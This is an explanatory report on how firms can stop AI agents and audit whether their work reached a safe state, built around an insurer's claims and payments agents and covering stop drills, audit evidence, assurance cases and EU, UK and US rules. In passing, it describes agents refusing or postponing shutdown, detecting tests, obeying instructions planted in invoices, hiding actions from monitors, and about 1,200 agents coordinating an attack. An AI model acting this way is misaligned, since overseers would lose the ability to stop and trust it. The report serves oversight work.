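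Several companies already offer schemes that let AI agents make payments, though most are for shopping rather than for paying suppliers' invoices. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties an agent's actions to a digitally signed mandate that sets out who the agent is, what it may do, how much it may spend and under what conditions. Visa's Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard's Agent Pay have tested agents that shop within preset limits, and both networks are building ways to register agents so that merchants can tell them from malicious bots. Stripe lets an agent use a customer's approved payment method without seeing the card details.

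Davidovic and Tourpe list revocation among the functions of the authorisation layer, alongside mandates. A customer who withdraws a mandate should therefore be able to stop only the payments that have not yet passed the authorisation check. If an agent has used £38,000 of a £50,000 mandate, withdrawing the mandate saves at most the remaining £12,000, so issuing small mandates protects the customer more reliably than revoking large ones quickly.

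Mandates may also make mistaken payments harder to recover. Payment law generally expects each order to trace back to an instruction that the account holder authorised, whereas a mandate authorises a whole class of payments in advance. Under the New York rules, a recipient's bank can cancel an order that nobody authorised. An insurer that had given its agent a broad mandate might find it hard to argue that a foolish payment was unauthorised, and would instead have to show that it was one of the listed mistakes. Davidovic and Tourpe note that current rules make it hard to distinguish unauthorised use from a user's negligence when an agent misdirects money.

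### One workflow that reads invoices and pays them

Many companies will want a single workflow to read invoices and pay them. Suppose the insurer combines its two agents this way, and they are again stopped after sending payment instructions for 25 of 40 invoices.

| Where the invoice had got to | Number | Safe state that applies | What staff do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, or waiting to be read, but not sent for payment | 15 | Documents | Discard the reading and read the invoice again |
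| Sent, and the bank has confirmed | 22 | Payments | Keep the reading, compare it with the invoice, and ask for a recall if it was wrong |
| Sent, with no answer | 3 | Payments | Keep the reading and ask the bank |

The payment rules replace the document rules when the program sends the payment instruction, not when the bank confirms it. Staff can delete an incorrect reading of a document before then, but afterwards it is evidence of what the insurer told its bank to do, and deleting it would make the mistake harder to trace.

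The program should save its record of each payment instruction before sending it, as Agent libOS does. If it stops between the two steps, a clerk makes an unnecessary phone call about an invoice marked as sent whose instruction never went out. If the program sent the instruction first, a stop before it saved the record could lead to a second payment.

The usual advice for restarting software also needs adjusting here. TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, an opinion article by the co-founder of a software company, recommends that a workflow that fails at step nine resume there instead of starting again at step one. That works for the 15 unsent invoices. The three unanswered ones failed at the sending step, so resuming there would send them again, and the program has to check with the bank before it continues.

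Rereading an invoice can also defeat an idempotency key. Suppose the program builds the key from the invoice number, and the agent reads "1017" the first time and "1071" the second. The bank would receive two different keys and pay twice. The key should come from the intake number that the post room gave the scan, which no model has to read. An invoice that a supplier sends by both post and email gets two intake numbers, so the insurer still needs a duplicate check that compares supplier, amount and invoice number.

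As with documents that decide a benefit, checking a sample is not enough for payments. The program should compare the amount and supplier on every invoice with the purchase order, and take the bank details from the insurer's own supplier file. An article in Gulf News says a company can let an agent check invoices without letting it pay them or edit suppliers' account numbers. If the part of the workflow that reads invoices has neither permission, a fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice can make it misread the invoice but cannot redirect a payment by himself.

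The insurer can also choose when invoices move from document processing to payment. If the agent pays each invoice as soon as it has read it, a stop at any time of day will leave some payments in progress. If it reads invoices all morning and a person releases the checked batch at three in the afternoon, most stops will come before any money has moved. Suppliers would wait a few hours longer, but on the morning of the alert all 40 invoices would still have been in document processing at ten o'clock, and the insurer would have had no payments to ask its bank about.

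## Whether a declared safe state can be audited

Suppose an auditor asks the insurer, a month after the security alert, whether its payments were in a safe state by noon on the day of the alert. People who think stopping the agent is enough can answer from one log entry, which gives the time the agent's login stopped working. People who want separate definitions have to show that five conditions held for the payments and another five for the claim forms. If nobody can check those conditions afterwards, that is a good reason to count stopping the agent as enough.

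### Tests with one question

*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a very simple test. The tester inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded conversation and notes whether the agent stops, postpones the shutdown, refuses it or asks for proof that the request is genuine. A firm could run this test on many old conversations. But it covers only the agent's reply, so it would miss a payment that the agent had already scheduled for later that day.

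*Stop Means Stop* checks for actions rather than replies. Its author wrote small programs that contain a stop control and no AI model, and decided before running each one what would count as a failure, so every test has a yes-or-no result. None of the six agent frameworks he tested fully met the guarantee that nothing happens after a pause, a cancellation or a timeout. In five of them, a request for human approval could pause one branch of the work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead, so a later refusal would not have prevented that action.

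To test even a plain stop properly, the tester has to try the login and look for parallel branches, queued messages and scheduled tasks.

### Turning a definition into checks

An auditor can check a written condition once the firm has recorded what evidence would show the condition is met and who has that evidence. For the claims agent, the checks might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it | Who holds the evidence |
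|---|---|---|
| Every original is present and unaltered | Every intake number has a scan, and each scan still matches its intake fingerprint | Post room; archive staff |
| Staff can trace each output | The auditor picks 20 rows and finds the source passage and model version for each | Database staff; the provider, for details of the model |
| Nobody can act on unreleased outputs | A settlement clerk tries to open a held row and fails | IT staff |
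| Staff can recall every released output | The release list agrees with the mailing company's log and the settled claims | Settlement staff; the mailing company |
| No document is overdue without a named person | Each overdue document has a name beside it, and those people confirm that they have it | Claims manager |

The payments agent needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that would show it | Who holds the evidence |
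|---|---|---|
| The stopped system can release nothing new | A test instruction from its login fails, and the bank lists no later instruction and no future-dated one that staff have not reviewed | IT staff; the bank |
| Every instruction sent has a known result, or somebody is pursuing it | The bank's answer on each instruction, or a case number and follow-up date | The bank; accounts staff |
| Nobody has blindly resent a payment | The bank's list of payments from every login, compared with the list of unknown outcomes | The bank; accounts staff |
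| The insurer's records match the bank's | The bank's statement for the closed day, compared with the ledger | The bank; accounts staff |
| Staff are making urgent payments by another route | The bank's confirmation of each one | The bank; payroll staff |

Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* suggests asking whether a payment is pending, completed or still stoppable. Staff have to check this on the day of the alert, because by evening it may be too late to stop the payment. Some document checks also have to be done that day. The auditor can compare fingerprints a month later, but nobody can find out then whether a clerk could have opened a held row on the day of the alert, so staff have to try opening one at the time and save the result.

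The bank holds most of the evidence about payments, while the insurer holds nearly all the evidence about claim forms. Payments therefore take longer to make safe but are in one respect easier to audit, because the insurer cannot edit the bank's list. A claims manager who wanted to pass an audit could write the list of names the night before. The insurer can make this harder by sending each night's fingerprints and due dates to storage that the claims department cannot change.

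The agent's own report should not count as evidence for any of these claims. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) describes a design in which an agent can plan, write and revise, but cannot mark a requirement as met. Separate observers collect the evidence, separate checks evaluate it, and evidence about an earlier version no longer counts once the work changes. Lu applies a similar rule to the software that carries out the stop, which should not be able to alter the criteria or the records. She also notes that checking a narrow condition can be easier than doing the original task, since a verifier can see whether a program is still running without understanding its purpose. That helps with the first payments check, but tracing a misread amount still requires someone who can read a claim form.

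Some checks will have no clear result. Zhu and Wang allow three verdicts: the authority behind the work has ended, it has not, or the evidence is insufficient. Under their method, a timeout never turns insufficient evidence into a confirmed stop. If a receiving system has no reliable way to answer queries about a request, block it, let it expire or issue a receipt, the method cannot confirm a stop there. The insurer's audit form also needs a box for insufficient evidence. With only "yes" and "no" to choose from, staff would be tempted to tick "yes" once the bank had not replied for long enough.

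Zhu and Wang also explain how accurate checks can together give a wrong answer. One system may report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another may report an empty incoming queue just before the message arrives. Both reports are correct, but the message is still on its way. The remedy is to match every message with an acknowledgement from the receiver. If the insurer's log shows 25 instructions, the auditor should look for 25 entries at the bank rather than rely on two empty queues.

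To test the records themselves, they wrote a separate program that checked the traces from their 17 simulated cases. It agreed with every result and rejected all 44 traces that they had altered and resealed to look consistent. An insurer could use a similar program on its own logs, though the checker would catch only the kinds of tampering its designers had thought of.

### Three different intervals

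An auditor also has to know which interval a firm has measured. Suppose the claims agent began misreading forms at 9:10 and the payments agent sent its first false payment at 9:48. The alert came at 10:00, and both agents lost their access at 10:01. By 10:40 staff had isolated the new rows and given the unread forms to a named clerk. Staff could not match the payments until the bank's statement arrived at 9:00 the next morning.

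| Interval | Starts with | Ends when | Claims agent | Payments agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | The first wrong action | The alert arrives | 50 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time to stop | The alert | The agent can no longer act | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Time to reach the safe state | The alert | Every condition in the definition holds | 40 minutes | 23 hours |

An auditor who looked only at the time to stop would rate the two agents equally. OpenAI's 35-second figure covers an even shorter interval, because it starts only at the decision to intervene. Before comparing two firms' figures, the auditor should check which events started and ended each measurement.

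Ahn's *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* proposes measuring safe-state latency, the time from detection until someone or something observes the safe state for that kind of work. This is a fair measure of how well staff respond, but a firm could score well on it after missing a fraud for a week. To measure detection time, the firm has to find the first wrong action in its logs afterwards or run a test in which it plants a fault at a known time.

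Ahn also wants firms to report the slowest cases as well as the average. If 19 stops each reach a safe state in an hour and one takes three days, the average is about four and a half hours, which is not close to any of the actual times.

### A record for each stop

For each incident, Ahn would have the firm record:

- the version of the policy in force;
- the action that the AI attempted;
- the rule or other basis for detecting a violation;
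- the times of detection, of blocking and of reaching the safe state;
- the human review and the approval to restart.

From this record, an auditor might find that the gate held a £9,400 payment under a rule on changed bank details, and that somebody approved the restart half an hour before anyone phoned the supplier. But the record centres on the action that triggered the stop, so the insurer would need to add the 25 instructions that had already gone out and what happened to each one.

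For documents, the auditor may need evidence from long before the stop. Help Net Security's *Who collects the keys when an AI agent retires?* (2026) describes an agent that helps decide who can have a loan for 18 months before a better model replaces it. Two years later, a rejected customer's lawyer asks why. To answer, the lender needs the model and prompt version that ran on the day of the decision, the data the agent saw, the tools it called and the policy in force. A copy of the agent's final settings covers only its last day, and routine clean-up often destroys the other records. After stopping its claims agent, the insurer should therefore suspend automatic deletion before any clean-up and keep the records for at least as long as the law requires.

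According to the same article, an agent's credentials can stay on the permissions list for months after the agent disappears from the company's inventory. An auditor should therefore test whether the credentials still work, even if the agent is no longer in the inventory.

Logs may also be incomplete. TechNation, a trade magazine, reports that the six agencies' May guidance names "obscure event records" among the risks of AI agents. In Cybernews, Ariel Parnes says that one of the hard parts of stopping an agent is proving afterwards what it did. Numbering log entries in sequence helps a little, because a jump from 117 to 119 shows that an entry is missing. But to find an action that the program never logged, the insurer needs somebody else's record. If the bank lists 26 instructions and the insurer's log has 25, the log is wrong. For claims, the insurer can compare its log with the mailing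 company's count of letters. A claims agent that copied customers' names into a private file might leave no trace with any outsider, so the insurer would have to rely on its own logs of network and file access.

### A test plan that nobody has carried out

Ahn also describes how to test the proposed safe-stop system as a whole. Testers would count how many forbidden actions the gate blocked, how many took effect anyway, and how many permitted actions it blocked by mistake. They would test the system against planted instructions, forged replies from tools, expired permissions, a broken network connection, a failed log, a faulty backup controller and staff who misuse their power to override the gate. At least two people would decide independently which actions count as forbidden. Testers would judge each result by its effects outside the system, so a forbidden payment that went through would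 be a failure even if the model's output described it as refused.

The plan compares three versions of the same application. One only filters the AI's output, one puts every outside action through the gate, and one uses an established type of safety monitor with a backup controller. Testers would also measure the harm caused by stopping, such as delayed treatment for a patient.

An assistant in a patent office is a close comparison to the claims work. It may search public documents but must not send unpublished applications to an unapproved address. Its safe state is an isolated queue with no outgoing access, a minimal incident record and an alert to an authorised officer. Testers could check this with made-up documents marked as confidential, and the insurer could do the same with made-up customers. A false citation in the assistant's report is harder to test for, because someone has to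 read the source and judge it.

Ahn carried out none of these tests, so the plan gives no evidence that the design works, though it is a useful checklist for an auditor. It leaves the number of tests to a later pilot study.

### Stop drills

Two articles from late 2026 propose a simpler exercise that a firm could run now. Tsipursky suggests having a test agent make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, and withdrawing its permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated tasks ended and the logs captured what happened. Tsipursky does not consider a green light on a dashboard sufficient evidence.

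Homeland Security News Wire calls this a stand-down drill and recommends running it with agents working as a team. It cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, into OpenAI's July incident. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on another company. Drills with one agent at a time could easily have missed this coordination.

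For the insurer, the drill could use ten payments in a test version of the bank's system, one dated for the next day and another being handled by a second agent. An employee would withdraw the agent's access after the fifth payment. The drill should continue until accounts staff have established what happened to all ten, because a drill that ends when the login fails has tested only the stop. Someone also has to check the next day whether the future-dated payment went out.

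A clean record in drills is weaker evidence than it looks. If a stop fails with probability p, the chance of n clean drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the record leaves room for, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 clean drills this gives 9.5%. The last column of the table shows how often a stop with a true failure rate of 1 in 20 would pass every drill.

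| Clean drills in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance of a clean record if one stop in 20 fails |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 81% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.6% |
| 299 | 1.0% | Below 0.01% |

One failure in 30 drills would raise the limit from 9.5% to about 15%. The same formula produced the limit of 0.29% for Baheri and Wei's 1,050 harmless runs.

A firm that ran one full drill each quarter would have four results after a year, too few to rule out a stop that fails more than half the time. It could test the simple part far more often, using a program to cut and restore the agent's access to the bank's test system 299 times in a night. The full drill, in which staff trace payments, would remain occasional, so an auditor should report the two counts separately. Changes to the system also reduce the value of old results. Lu recommends checking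 again after any relevant change, so an insurer that updates its agent every month and runs one drill a night would get only about 30 drills on any one version.

The formula assumes that drills resemble real stops, and they may not. Suppose one real stop in eight happens at night, and all of those fail because nobody is there to phone the bank. Thirty daytime drills would all succeed, although the true failure rate is 12.5%. Staff who know that a drill is coming are also better prepared than for a real alert, and a capable agent may detect a test and behave differently. The agent's behaviour matters less when the stop works by revoking credentials.

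The insurer can reduce the difference between drills and real stops by running drills at random times, including weekends. Tsipursky also proposes planting a hostile instruction in a document that the agent has to summarise, to test whether the agent treats it as an order. False alarms can provide further evidence. If a sampling rule needlessly stops a healthy claims agent about four times a year, each stop interrupts real work without warning and is handled by whoever is on duty. Staff can time these stops and check the same conditions as in a drill, which gives the insurer evidence that no rehearsal can provide.

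### Assurance cases

A firm may have fingerprints, bank statements and drill results and still not have shown that the work was safe. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about safety. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes a main claim that rests on smaller claims, which in turn rest on evidence. Each step in the argument also lists the assumptions it depends on.

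The insurer's top claim might be that stopping the payments agent never causes a supplier to receive the same money twice. It would rest on two smaller claims, that the program saves an idempotency key before sending each instruction and that the bank carries out only one instruction per key. A test that kills the program at random moments could support the first, and the bank's contract and a trial with repeated requests could support the second. One assumption would be that the bank keeps each key for longer than a copy of the request can stay in transit.

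Written assumptions give an auditor specific claims to check. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine only if their body heat is visible through their clothes, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what they wear. In the payments case, an auditor could ask the bank how long it keeps its keys. If it keeps them for 24 hours and staff sometimes re-send instructions after a weekend, the argument would fail at that step even though every drill had succeeded.

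Suppliers can write cases for their own parts, and the deployer can build on them. The company that manages the insurer's logins might claim that a revoked token stops working within a minute, as long as every system checks tokens with it. The insurer would then have to show that the bank connection makes this check. Adler and Klaes also recommend attaching measurements to claims and assumptions, so that the firm finds out during normal operation when one is false. The insurer could count how often a look-up at the bank misses a payment that later appears on the statement. One missed payment would show that staff cannot rely on look-ups.

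An auditor using a checklist can confirm that every document exists without seeing why the documents together make the system safe. But a checklist is faster and cheaper than an assurance case and requires less skill. The workshop that Adler and Klaes report found other drawbacks to assurance cases. Different auditors may reach different verdicts on the same case, few people know both safety engineering and data science, and suppliers may not want to reveal how their products work. Adler and Klaes also cite research that found no plausible justification for relying on existing methods of quantifying confidence in an assurance case when deciding whether to put a critical system into use. Their proposal was for autonomous machinery, but the safety cases behind OpenAI's Control Room apply the same idea to AI research.

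An assurance case can also expose a weak definition of a safe state, such as "the agent's access is revoked". Ahn distinguishes reproducible results from results that measure the right thing. A test of revoked access would be reproducible, but revoked access is only one piece of evidence for the claim that no supplier gets paid twice. An auditor reading the assurance case would see that nothing in the argument covers the three unanswered payments.

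The firm could still choose a weak top-level claim for its argument. Ahn suggests keeping a history of every change to a threshold, so that nobody can quietly move it after a bad result, and checking the reason for each "not applicable". An auditor can also test the definition against past incidents that everyone agrees were unsafe. Knight Capital would have counted as safe under a definition that required only "no open orders", and Santander's customers would probably have counted as safe under one that required only matching records. The insurer can use these incidents even if it has had no serious ones of its own.

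## Who decides what counts as safe

An auditor can show that the insurer's definition of a safe state is too weak, but somebody with authority over the work has to replace it. Who that should be depends on which of the three views of safe states one accepts. If stopping is enough, the decision can rest with whoever can stop the system, usually a security team or the model's provider. If one formal definition serves every domain, its drafters decide for everybody who uses it. If each kind of work needs its own definition, the people who know claims or payments should write it.

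### Four decisions

"Declaring a safe state" covers four separate decisions, and the best person to make one of them may be a poor choice for another.

| Decision | The insurer's version | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| What the safe state is | Five conditions for claim forms and five for payments | Weeks, before the agent starts work |
| Where the thresholds lie | Six wrong forms in a sample of 200; three instructions without a reply from the bank | Weeks, with a review after each incident |
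| Who may order a stop | The night-shift analyst, the claims manager or an automatic check | Seconds or minutes |
| Who may approve a restart | Somebody other than the person who wants the agent back | Hours or days |

Stopping is urgent, and in most office work a needless stop does little harm, so it makes sense to let many people order a stop. Suppose three employees each have a 50% chance of noticing, independently, that the payments agent has gone wrong. If any of them can stop it, the chance that somebody does is 87.5%. Letting more people stop the agent also leads to more false alarms. If ten people can each stop it and each does so needlessly once every two years, the insurer has five needless stops a year.

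Restarting is less urgent than stopping, and a mistaken restart can repeat the original harm, so fewer people should be able to approve a restart than can stop the system. If two approvers investigate separately and each misses a remaining fault one time in five, both would miss it one time in 25. They would do little better than one approver if they both relied on the same one-page summary.

Changing a threshold shifts the burden of errors from one group to another. If the insurer raises the limit from six wrong forms to ten, its clerks do less rechecking and more customers get the wrong settlement. A claims manager whose budget pays the clerks should not set the limit alone, even if she is the best person to describe the safe state.

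### What Article 14 settles

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text of the EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Among other things, overseers must be able to interrupt a system with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The insurer could not tell from this whether a payments agent that lost its login at 10:01 had complied.

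Read literally, the article requires the system to halt safely, so revoking a login might be enough. But the article also gives the purpose of oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A halt that leaves 180 people without wages does not obviously achieve that. Even this broader reading would do little about a supplier being paid twice, since only the insurer loses money.

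The provider must identify the oversight measures before it sells the system or puts it into service. It can build them in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk of the kind the Act covers, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory text, adds that the system should help overseers decide if, when and how to intervene.

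The law therefore gives the decision to stop mainly to the deployer's staff and leaves the provider to define much of what counts as safe. Article 14 mentions neither numerical thresholds nor restarts. A company that sells the same invoice-paying product to 300 insurers can hardly work out what each of them needs to ask its bank. This is less of a problem if an insurer builds its own agent on somebody else's model, because the Act also counts an organisation as a provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. The insurer would then be both provider and deployer.

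Whether any of these duties apply depends on what the system does. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and the insurer's two agents are probably not among them.

| Use | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copying household claim forms into a database | Probably not | The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover |
| Paying approved supplier invoices | Probably not | The list has no entry for making payments |
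| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Yes | Annex III names it, with an exception for detecting financial fraud |
| Assessing for a public authority who qualifies for a benefit | Yes | Annex III names essential public assistance |
| Sorting benefit applications or copying their details | Often not | The Act exempts narrow procedural tasks unless the system profiles people |

The Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data and classifying incoming documents as examples of narrow tasks. Most of the claims agent's work fits that description. But the exemption depends on the task, so the agent would need to be reassessed if it began recommending which applicants should get a benefit. A British insurer would come under the Act only through its business in the EU, for example if people there used the system's output.

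The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside regulated products, and notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for existing systems. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), by the FPF, a privacy think tank, shows that general application of the Act still began in August 2026.

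### What a standards body can add

The law firm CMS cites delayed standards as one reason for the postponement. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission publishes a reference to such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements. A standard could therefore determine in practice what "a safe state" means.

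Standards bodies can bring together engineers from many firms, and their work gives auditors a common basis for comparison. But they are slow, and participation takes time that small firms and the public rarely have. The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025. One oversight standard also has to suit exam marking, border control and credit scoring. It could reasonably require every provider to state how long its safe state lasts and who checks it, but it could not specify how long an insurer's bank keeps idempotency keys. Standards for safe states differ even within the car industry, so agreeing on a list of questions seems more achievable than agreeing on the answers.

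### The provider, the deployer and the process owner

The 2026 Singapore Consensus divides the work differently from Article 14. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced it after a meeting in May, along with a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). One of its ten principles is interruptibility, which means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the controls for doing so.

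Under this principle, developers build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning, along with intermediate steps such as slowing or isolating the agent. Deployers set the thresholds for intervening, according to their circumstances and tolerance for risk. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for halting it and, where necessary, reversing its effects. For the insurer's payments, that would be the insurer or its cloud provider, and neither can reverse a transfer that has reached a supplier's bank. The duty makes more sense as a condition to meet beforehand, so that the firm does not let an agent act where nobody could put things right.

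Bengio and colleagues describe how practices are converging but do not test whether deployers choose good thresholds. They also note that some practices are much more mature than others.

The provider is best placed to detect faults in the model. If a new version starts misreading sevens, the provider may see complaints from 50 customers before any one of them has enough cases to notice. It can also stop the model for all customers at once. But it usually cannot see the status of a customer's payments, and it loses revenue and goodwill with every stop. It is therefore well placed to order a stop over a model fault, but not to declare a customer's work safe.

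The deployer bears many of the losses, holds the contracts with the bank and can change the workflow. But it also profits from a loose safety threshold when its customers bear the harm. Not every deployer can carry out its own decisions, either. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security software, so it benefits from a high figure, but even half that percentage would be a serious gap.

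In the deployer's organization, the process owner is responsible for the results of one workflow. At the insurer, this is the head of accounts, who knows that the bank's cut-off is at four and that the 28th is payday. Someone further from the work is unlikely to write a better definition of a safe state. But she also has targets, which she misses when the agent is stopped. She could draft the safe state and order a stop herself, while a risk officer who does not depend on the agent agrees the thresholds and approves the restart with her. This would use her knowledge without relying on her to resist the pressure to keep the agent running.

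The agent should have no part in setting these limits. According to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, the six cyber agencies make system designers responsible for deciding which actions need human approval. But Bengio and colleagues cite evidence from AI companies that people who see many confirmation prompts begin to accept them without looking. People would probably do the same with a restart form that appeared 30 times a month, which is another reason to keep needless stops rare.

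### Letting the firm choose and a regulator examine the choice

Financial regulators can use a firm's knowledge without relying entirely on its judgement. In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority introduced operational resilience rules in March 2022 for banks, insurers, payment firms and some others. Each firm must identify its important business services, which are services to clients whose disruption could cause the clients intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. For each service, the firm sets an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it considers tolerable, and this must include a time limit.

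The firm then maps the people, systems and suppliers that the service depends on, and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible conditions. Its board approves a written self-assessment. Since March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within their tolerances. The regulator generally lets the firm set the tolerance, but it can ask for the self-assessment and challenge the reasoning.

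A regulator can compare many firms. If nine insurers decide that an urgent home claim can wait two days and a tenth decides on three weeks, the regulator can ask the tenth to explain. It also has powers that an auditor lacks. Its main weakness is that it reviews each firm only occasionally, and mostly through documents the firm wrote. Much can go wrong between reviews, as it did at Knight Capital, whose controls had been certified.

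For the insurer, these rules would put claims work ahead of supplier payments, because settling claims is a service to customers, whereas paying the roofing firm's invoice is normally part of the insurer's own administration. That order makes sense for interruptions, since a family with a flooded house can wait less easily than a supplier on 30-day terms. It makes less sense for wrong actions, because a payments agent that keeps running while it pays a fraudster does not exceed a limit on disruption.

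A time limit could encourage an early restart. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's guidance, firms should generally not keep a service within its tolerance if doing so would increase the risk of harm to clients. The insurer would have to record who may make that judgement; otherwise, the manager facing the deadline will make it.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, also starts from the firm's own assessment. For each function, a firm sets a recovery time objective (how soon the function must be back) and a recovery point objective (how much recent data the firm can accept losing). For payments, the recovery point objective should be close to zero. If an agent sends an instruction every five seconds, losing the last ten minutes of its log means losing track of 120 payments. DORA requires firms to carry out checks,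 including reconciliations, when they recover from an incident, which comes much closer to describing a safe state for payments than anything in Article 14.

The same approach would probably suit hospitals, benefits offices and water companies, which already have supervisors and provide services the public can name. It would work much less well for a furniture shop whose agent pays 30 invoices a month, because the shop has no such supervisor and a full self-assessment could cost more than the agent saves. Private auditors might fill the gap, but they want to be hired again. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR telling a state senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with AI companies.

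For AI agents, a firm should set a second limit, on the harm it will accept from wrong actions. The insurer might decide that urgent claims can wait no more than two days and that it will never have more than £15,000 of payments awaiting a response from the bank. These limits can conflict on payday, when paying everyone on time may mean sending more instructions while the bank is not responding. The firm should settle in advance which limit takes priority and who decides, then let the regulator examine that choice along with the limits.

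### The people who bear the harm

The people affected by the work are the best judges of how long they can bear a stop, and they have no revenue at stake in keeping the agent running. Mrs Hale, the customer with the burst pipe, knows whether her kitchen is usable, and the insurer may not. But there are many such people, most never see the system, and they want different things. Customers with urgent claims may want the agent back today, while those whose amounts it misread want it kept off.

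The law mostly involves affected people after a decision has been made. As Bengio and colleagues point out, Article 86 of the AI Act gives them a right to an explanation of the main elements of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. It does not give them a say in where the thresholds lie. The insurer could do more at little cost. It could ask 100 recent claimants how long they could have waited, and use the answers to set the time limit. It could also treat three complaints about wrong amounts in one day as a trigger for a stop, which would give customers some power to start one without making them responsible for running it.

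### Governments that could order a stop

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress on 23 July. It would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users' access to it or suspend particular accounts. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred.

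Such incidents include an AI system hiding its actions from a monitor, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The insurer's incident would fall far below the financial threshold. An AI agent that made £130 million of duplicate payments, as Santander did, might reach it, depending on how much the bank recovered.

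An order would take effect at once. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day. The bill has no separate procedure for lifting an order once the danger has passed.

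A government can weigh harm to people who are neither the provider's customers nor its shareholders, and it can act when a company will not. But it knows very little about the work that depends on the model, and an order to stop it would still rely on the company's cooperation, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, find that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to a system that had escaped its deployer's control. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who decides to stop a system instead of how to stop it.

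California is considering a similar power. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* describes Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September, which set up an expert review but did not require any company to install a switch. In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that would have required a full shutdown capability. The review's recommendations, published in November, include state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. California's plan therefore covers restarts more completely than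 the federal bill does.

None of this was law in early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown | Introduced in the House, 23 July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal standards institute write standards for controlling AI agents | Introduced 15 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Keep people in control of complex AI systems, as its sponsor describes it | Introduced in the House, 24 September; the Senate had blocked fast-tracking of a separate bill with the same name on 16 September |
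| California's recommendations | Let the state order an emergency shutdown | Newsom planned a further executive order for the week of 7 December |

CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that a further executive order would let agencies prepare for laws that the legislature has yet to pass. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of a power to stop AI systems and of definitions of harms and acceptable risks.

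### What a payment firm would do without its model

A government or provider that stops a model also stops work at firms that have done nothing wrong. Lieu gave AI that carries out financial transactions as one reason for his bill, CFO Dive reports. A payment firm's agent might check and release 1,000 customer payments an hour, day and night. When the model stops, the firm's program still has its bank login, its scheduled payments and any instructions the bank hasn't answered. If the program needs the model to interpret the bank's answers, the firm also loses its way of finding out what happened to those instructions.

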